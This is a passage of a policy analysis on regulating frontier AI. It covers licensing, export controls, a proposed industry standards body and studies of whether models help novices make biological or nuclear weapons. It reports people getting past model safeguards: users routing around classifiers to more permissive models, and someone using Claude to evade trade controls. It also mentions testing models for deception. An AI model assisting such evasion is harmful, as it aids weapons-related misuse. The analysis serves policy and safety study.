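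The European Union has gone further without requiring approval. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it directly or through independent experts, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

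| Law or proposal | Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | Independent check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 15 days | Licensed verifier, every six months | None |
| SB 53, California | 15 days | None required | None |
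| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | None required | None |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Commission can evaluate the model | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Lawyers could argue over whether "new" exempts existing laws. If it doesn't, large developers could go almost a year without a legal duty to publish a risk framework, because the state duties would end on enactment and the federal duty would begin up to a year later.

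### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a federal agency. AI companies would provide most of the funding. Most board members would be independent, Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

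Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, the plan could become licensing by a private body, because every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from.

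Kahn reports that Altman called the proposal "thoughtful" and that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. But in the first year after FINRA itself gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that deserved the label. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers whose debt they rated. They would use only non-industry money to define what counts as safe, and let companies pay for shared testing tools.

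Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of 2026. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accord companies signed in September provided for outside auditors instead.

### An auditor who cannot say no

Supporters of pre-release approval reply that an auditor who cannot stop a release may find the danger too late. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model from its first day of operation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a precise plan for making them compulsory, Kahn reports.

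The FRONTIER Act is open to this criticism because a developer could release a model without waiting for its verifier. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, but by then the public might already be using the model. An order could still limit the damage from a hosted model but would come too late for an open-weight one. The bill requires a new report when a developer publishes a model's weights, but the developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time. A compulsory notice period, like the 30 days in Hassabis's plan, would give the Secretary time to act without requiring approval for every release.

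The choice also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In the earlier illustration, approval cost $2 billion a year and prevented one in five catastrophes, each costing $1 trillion. Audits and emergency orders might prevent only one in ten, delay one model a year by a month at a cost of $190 million, and cost $100 million to run. On these assumptions, and excluding companies' compliance costs, the lighter system would be worth its cost if the yearly probability of catastrophe were above about 0.3%. Approval would be better above about 1.7%, where its extra protection would be worth more than the additional $1.71 billion it costs. If most of the danger came from open weights, emergency orders would prevent far fewer than one in ten catastrophes, and approval would become the better choice at a lower probability.

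## The case against licensing and export controls

Some critics of licensing and export controls doubt that frontier models add much to the risk of catastrophe. Others accept that they do, but expect the controls to fail or to do more harm than they prevent. Both groups tend to oppose the same bills, but different evidence would change their minds. For example, a trial in which a model helped novices make a virus should worry the first group, but it would not sway someone who believes that anyone barred from one model can download another.

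Doubts about catastrophic risk from AI were prominent in 2023. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan have since made arguments against licensing that would hold even if the models were dangerous.

### Regulating uses instead of models

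*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replies to the licensing proposal of Anderljung and colleagues. Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can build a general model that is good only for harmless work, any more than they can build a computer that is useless for writing blackmail letters. A model does nothing until someone uses it, so Howard wants the law to regulate use. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it. A company that connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass safety checks first.

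Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that better model safeguards won't solve the problem of misuse. For example, a criminal who wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password could have a model collect personal details from social media, pick a target and write a friendly email. Each request could have come from a marketing department. Only the criminal's own program, which joins the steps together, would reveal the plan, and the model's developer never sees that program. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which help whether a person or a model wrote the email.

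Anderljung and colleagues agree that developers often can't tell whether a request is harmful, but they see this as a reason for licensing. If safeguards can't separate good uses from bad, an authority may have to keep some abilities off the market. Howard draws the opposite conclusion because he expects the law to catch the person who causes the harm. That works for most fraud, but it works badly against a foreign intelligence officer or a terrorist who plans to die in the attack. The objection is therefore persuasive for nearly all uses of AI but weakest for the rare attacks that supporters of licensing have in mind.

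Lawmakers sometimes restrict a useful product because a few buyers misuse it. American pharmacies must keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter and record who buys them, because some people use it to make methamphetamine. But that rule is closer to the customer checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose than to a licence for each model.

Export law already regulates some uses. For example, an ordinary computer needs a licence if it is going to a missile programme. Howard's principle is compatible with controls of that kind, but it is a strong argument against the June directive, which covered every foreign user regardless of what they did with the model.

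### What a regulator would have to prove

A regulator who wants to restrict a model should be able to show that the danger comes from that model rather than from the internet or last year's models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this marginal risk. The steps were written for open-weight models, but a regulator could also apply them to a closed one. The middle column below gives one of the paper's examples, the use of models to find software flaws. The right-hand column shows how the steps would apply if a regulator wanted to refuse a model because it might help someone make a pathogen.

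| Step | Finding software flaws, as of 2024 | Refusing a model over pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically | Who would attack, with which pathogen, skills and money |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | What that attacker could do with textbooks, search engines and older models |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' use of the same tools | Which obstacles remain, such as checks on DNA orders |
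| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | How much further the attacker gets with the new model |
| Ease of new defences | Models can improve testing tools and help spot attacks | Whether laboratories, suppliers and health agencies could adapt in time |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Which assumptions, if wrong, would reverse the decision |

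Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models had already caused a great deal of that harm and good defences looked hard to build. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were too incomplete to show an added danger by themselves, although the danger might still exist.

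*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. To pass such a test in June, the Commerce Department would have had to show what Fable offered a foreign spy that GPT-5.5 did not, but it published no such comparison.

The 2024 judgement about software flaws depends heavily on defenders having the best tools. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could use it first, and publishing its weights the same day would have removed that advantage. A regulator could therefore use the same six steps to justify a short restriction on a model that was much better at hacking than any earlier model.

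A strict version of the test would make prevention impossible, because a regulator would have to wait until criminals had successfully used a model that was already on the market. Trials can provide evidence earlier, but a good one may take longer than the gap between two releases. The choice of baseline also matters. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was. A regulator who compared every model with the tools of an earlier year, such as 2022, would notice the rise but would still have to decide which release raised the risk too far.

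The comparison can also go out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards. Fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards further.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps leave out the benefits of releasing a model and any dangers that nobody has thought of. An authority might weigh the benefits with a calculation like the one that gave a break-even probability for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI because no record of similar events or precise model exists to supply the probabilities, and people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are right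 that the probabilities are unreliable. In the earlier illustration, raising the yearly probability from 0.1% to 5% turned a large loss into a large gain. But an official who approves a model also relies on a guess about the risk, even if nobody writes it down.

The demand for proof of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing technology already poses, applies to both licensing and export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a crude test of marginal risk in its 2025 rule on model weights, which exempted closed models roughly level with the best model whose weights had been published.

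### Power in few hands

Howard's main objection is that licensing would leave the strongest models with a few companies and governments. He argues that if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society, licensing is unnecessary but does limited damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the people who hold a model's weights can study it, retrain it and use it to build a better one, while everyone else gets a restricted chat service. Those left out would have a strong incentive to steal the weights, train their own model or join the institutions that control access. A licensing board would decide who could build such models, and Howard thinks it might become the most powerful group in the world.

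This argument is awkward for supporters of licensing because the more powerful they think a model is, the more they should worry about who controls it.

However, power over AI would also be unequal without licensing. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though no law required it. A company with no outside supervision can use a powerful model internally for months without telling anyone. A licence that covered internal use could restrain the company as well as protect it from competitors.

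Howard would rather see open models at the frontier. He accepts that some people would use them to hurt others, but expects most people to use them "to create, and to protect". Having more defenders than attackers helps when defenders can repair the damage, as when thousands of programmers work on a flaw in a web server. But even thousands of virologists can't recall a contagious virus once one person has released it. Wider access could therefore make people safer from hackers but less safe from pathogens.

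*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explores other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers access without publishing the weights. That would help research, but it would not satisfy Howard, because the company would still decide who got access.

Export controls concentrate access to frontier models in some countries, and a control that Washington imposed for fear of China could lead other countries to use Chinese models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the directive on Fable and Mythos showed allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight. It warns that other governments may respond by building their own models or relying more on open ones. Many open models are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's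 Qwen models.

### Rules written with the largest companies

Licensing can protect large companies even if nobody intends it to. If an application costs $10 million to prepare, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for a company with $50 million. The larger company can also afford to hire lawyers and former officials to help shape the rules. David Sacks worried about this kind of "regulatory capture".

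Critics cited the unpublished White House framework for voluntary review as an example of rules that favor large companies, which had seen the framework and could prepare for it, while most open-source developers had to guess what it said. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition that asked for its publication, according to Stan. Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A week later, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered.

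The framework would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This weakens the complaint about the preview, because the open-source developers who missed it had the least to comply with. A small company training a strong closed model had more reason to object.

Not all large companies want tighter rules. A letter of 24 July, hosted by Microsoft, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Its backers included Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Nvidia sells the chips that run open and closed models, so it profits when more people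 use either.

RUSI is more worried that the government will capture the companies. A developer negotiating alone would find it hard to refuse an official request, especially after the Pentagon has labelled it a supply-chain risk. It may not want to refuse, since becoming a trusted partner could help it win government contracts. RUSI thinks a shared standard would make it easier for companies to resist pressure.

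Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by publishing the rules and sparing small firms. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by placing its heaviest duties on companies with billions in revenue. Capture is therefore a stronger objection to secret or discretionary rules than to a published licensing law. Among export controls, the objection applies most to private letters, which let officials bargain with one company at a time.

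### The cost of waiting

Licensing officials have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a model that then helps kill people, the victims can be identified and the officials have to explain themselves to Congress, but if they delay a useful model, nobody can say who would have been better off. Economists have made the same complaint about drug regulators since the 1970s.

Network defenders have the clearest complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers make models useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose a valuable tool while determined attackers train their own. A review scheme can reduce this problem by giving trusted partners early access, but large organisations are the easiest to trust and the best able to use the model. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) lists schools,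 hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. A small hospital that isn't a partner has to wait for the public release. An export control can deny foreign defenders access altogether, and the June directive led Anthropic to cut off American defenders too.

Supporters of controls can reply that the hospital may still gain from the delay if software companies use it to fix products the hospital runs. This is true of flaws in widely used software, provided the hospital installs the updates. But those fixes don't help with mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network.

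The harm to patients from delaying a model is harder to judge. Suppose a model helps discover a medicine that will save 12,000 lives a year. If delaying the model by a month delays the medicine by a month, 1,000 people die who would have lived. But new medicines spend years in clinical trials, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats those trials as a bottleneck even if AI speeds up discovery. If candidate medicines are already waiting for trials, one discovered a month later may reach patients at much the same time. In that case, making trials faster would save more lives than releasing models sooner.

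Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that several kinds of research on how models work and fail require the weights. Licensing that only delayed the release of a hosted model would do little to hinder this research, but while a ban on publishing weights lasted, much of it would be confined to the companies that built the models.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to limit the damage from an attack and keep working. They call licences, export controls and bans on open weights "nonproliferation" and argue that all of them are brittle. If someone steals the weights, or training becomes much cheaper, a country that relied on keeping models scarce has little else to protect it. Scarcity is also a weakness when thousands of products depend on the same few models, because one flaw can affect them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows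 in the 2000s for a similar reason.

Resilience means putting obstacles at later stages of an attack. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and equipment as well as advice, so companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous supplies. Software makers can patch their products and pay people who report flaws. In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also propose that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real, but they don't regard it as specific to AI, because the same obstacles would stop an attacker who had learned everything from the internet.

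Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay gives three signs that a government intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification: officials act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who are not responsible for it, and bypass the normal process of government. The June directive showed all three, though a licensing law would at least have gone through Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure and accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They think restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run but can gain only a few months, because open models follow so closely.

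Opponents of these controls also point to the history of encryption. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. This history suggests that officials can underestimate a technology's value to defenders. The comparison applies less well to pathogens, because a recipe for a virus doesn't protect people the way encryption does.

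By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling resilience the most neglected defence and writing that it "must become central". They expected AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

A government could build resilience and restrict models at the same time, and a few months' delay is useful if people spend it repairing their systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience takes money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has often failed to provide. They conclude that the government needs to get better at ordinary policymaking. A supporter of licensing could conclude that controls are needed in the meantime, since one office can hold back a model long before Congress funds new defences in every hospital.

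Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, though they think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply, argued that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion were already failing or soon would. The case for resilience doesn't depend on those predictions, but it requires defences to improve about as fast as attackers' tools.

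Strengthening defenses is hardest in biology, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the most concrete catastrophic risk. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and make, and a contagious virus can cross the world in that time. Screening DNA orders also doesn't stop someone who owns a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Howard, who would rather secure such equipment than restrict AI, acknowledges that hardening all those machines would be "a big job".

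## Whether AI models raise the risk of biological and nuclear attack

Biological defences improve slowly, which gives governments a reason to restrict models in the meantime, but only if the models help people make pathogens. Researchers have looked for such help by giving models test questions, comparing attack plans that people wrote with and without a model, watching novices work in a laboratory, and examining what real users tried to do.

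A high test score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but this is weak evidence of danger because an attacker also has to ask the right questions, spot wrong answers and make the experiments work. A study of written plans can test how well people do the first two, and a laboratory trial can test all three. Cases of real misuse show who is trying to misuse models and what they want, but seldom show how much the model helped.

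### Written plans and test questions

In a RAND study published in January 2024, teams of three planned an imaginary biological attack. Each member could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study had only about a dozen main teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

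OpenAI published a larger trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave half of each group GPT-4, and asked everyone to research the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, which was reassuring about the models of 2023.

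By early 2025, test scores were much less reassuring. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The virologists themselves averaged a surprisingly low 21.1% on the questions that don't need images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This is partly because each question lists several statements, and a person scores only by identifying every true one. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a question with seven statements entirely right only 21% of the time. A model that is right 89% of the time would score 44%, so a modest lead on each statement would double the score.

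Anthropic tested written plans again in 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it hadn't concluded that it was.

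Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, point out that trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. Their study had 57 novices. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks either with models or without them. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

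Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

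This is good evidence that a model can help an untrained person answer hard biology questions. But most of the question sets depended on the same ten people, and all the work took place at a computer.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

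The organisers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could search the internet, but the organisers blocked AI tools. Both groups used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which participants had used a model.

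Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. On average, people with models also got further through the steps of the other tasks.

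Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than double the chance of success.

The range is wide because so few people finished. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

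The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of carrying out one complete project. But participants also had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could spend years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* notes that judging what the result means for biosecurity requires assumptions about many things outside the trial.

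### Why high scores did not become results

A model can beat virologists on a written test and still be a poor guide for a beginner. Experts write the test questions and know which details to include. A novice may leave out an important detail, or accept an answer that a virologist would recognize as wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Forty per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Better use of the models might have helped, but participants who used them more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

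Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed a task in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a set and joined them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

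Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of those people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had started from a correct design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, better advice might have made a substantial difference to this task.

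Biosecurity specialists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed takes years of experience. The Active Site trial supports their claim about basic techniques, because more than half the participants without AI models learned to grow cells.

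If people can learn basic laboratory work from the internet, models add little danger at that stage, even if the total danger is higher than officials had thought. This complicates the case for restricting models. Models would add the most danger where a beginner needs expert judgement, but the models of 2025 often failed to provide it.

People who doubt the danger can reasonably infer from the trial that test scores greatly exaggerate what a novice can do. People who fear it can rightly reply that the trial tested models that are now out of date, and that models are improving much faster than laboratory work is getting harder. The trial is strong evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

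### The models of 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that most hurt participants' results, and that they handle badly written questions better, so they suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find a larger effect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models answer biology questions better but still have trouble designing plasmids (small rings of DNA) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). These findings are compatible, since choosing correctly from a set of DNA pieces is easier than designing something new.

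Older tests are also becoming less useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish newer models from older ones. Models have recently improved mostly on the harder tasks, which in theory matter more for real attacks.

Anthropic's system cards, which report its testing of each model, use two levels of biological and chemical danger. A model at the CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the CB-2 level could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

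In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the November system card. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to complete a task with Mythos 5.2's help. Of the 16 people whose task involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how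 new an idea was.

Mythos 5.2 therefore seems to save capable people a lot of time on reading and calculation without giving them a workable new design. These figures are estimates by graders and participants, which are less reliable than a comparison with people working without a model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would reach it. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, called for new tests, larger human trials and independent risk assessments.

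Anthropic's current claims about CB-1 are stronger than the doubts it expressed about Opus 4 in 2025. But no public laboratory trial as large as Active Site's has tested whether novices can do more with models of this generation.

### What real users have tried

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could also serve a weapons programme. One case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models.

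In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because its classifiers block such research on stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. A third user had a stronger model, Opus 5, draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, but Anthropic's classifiers didn't block it because it focused on weakening a virus.

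Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and presents the cases as evidence of dual-use research rather than of an imminent attack. Andrew Weber, a biosecurity specialist who saw the findings before publication, went further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. The published details don't establish that, though it may be true of some of the programmes. A vaccine researcher could also want to know how a virus evades immunity.

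These cases suggest that novices may be the wrong people to study, since the users were working scientists, some with access to secure laboratories. The short history of biological terrorism also suggests that skill matters. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, tried and failed to cause mass deaths with anthrax and botulinum toxin before it turned to sarin gas. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory. A model that makes a skilled person somewhat more capable could therefore be more dangerous than one that makes beginners much more capable.

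### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear attacker faces a different obstacle, which is getting fissile material that a chatbot can't supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. The United States spent more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the material, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

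The need for design knowledge has been a weak barrier to building a nuclear bomb for decades. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one using public information, and within about three years they had a design that experts considered credible. A model might shorten that work, but the designers would still lack the fissile material for a bomb.

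Terrorists without nuclear material gain little from better advice. A state that already has reactors, engineers and money could gain more, for instance by running an enrichment plant better or disguising its purchases. Anthropic's September report describes a non-nuclear case of disguised purchasing, in which a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, write emails that hid the real buyer, and get round European trade controls. Each request looked like ordinary office work. AI models might also help a state deliver a weapon. A group in Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software, although its one known rocket test appears to have failed.

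Governments already control nuclear materials through guards, inspections and export licences for specialised equipment. These controls work even against someone who has a perfect weapon design. A model would raise nuclear risk most by helping a state evade them, and a licensing authority would struggle to detect that ability because it consists of ordinary tasks like writing emails and comparing suppliers.

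The US Atomic Energy Act also treats data about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted, even if a private person works it out independently. This makes it hard to test models, because most AI companies cannot lawfully hold the secrets they would need to check the answers. Herzog and colleagues observe that companies may be the first to notice a model's new ability but need weapons experts to judge whether it creates a real danger.

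Anthropic addressed this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA experts examined Claude, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier to distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. In preliminary tests, the classifier was right 96% of the time. Such figures can mislead when dangerous conversations are rare. If one conversation in a million were dangerous and a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous conversation. So the classifier is more useful for choosing conversations to review than for identifying criminals.

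A licensing law would help against nuclear risk mainly by requiring every developer to have its models tested by people with security clearances, as Anthropic did voluntarily. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would put testing in the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA. The power to deny a model a license would add much less, because an attacker would still need nuclear material.

### Acting on a danger nobody can rule out

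According to Herzog and colleagues, several leading developers added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. METR attributes the timing to the models' scores on biology tests. Companies could use the scores to argue that the risk was low until models began to outperform experts, although the higher scores didn't prove that the models were dangerous.

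A company can sensibly act on such doubts because safeguards impose a fairly small burden and are easy to adjust. When Fable's safeguards blocked too much harmless biology, Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). By November, biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). A legal ban on releasing a model would impose a far greater burden and be slower to correct.

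Failing to rule out a danger may also provide little evidence of how likely it is. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags every dangerous model and half of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, so it would be a mistake to treat every flagged model as probably dangerous. If models improve until the test flags all of them, that chance falls to 5%, the same as without the test.

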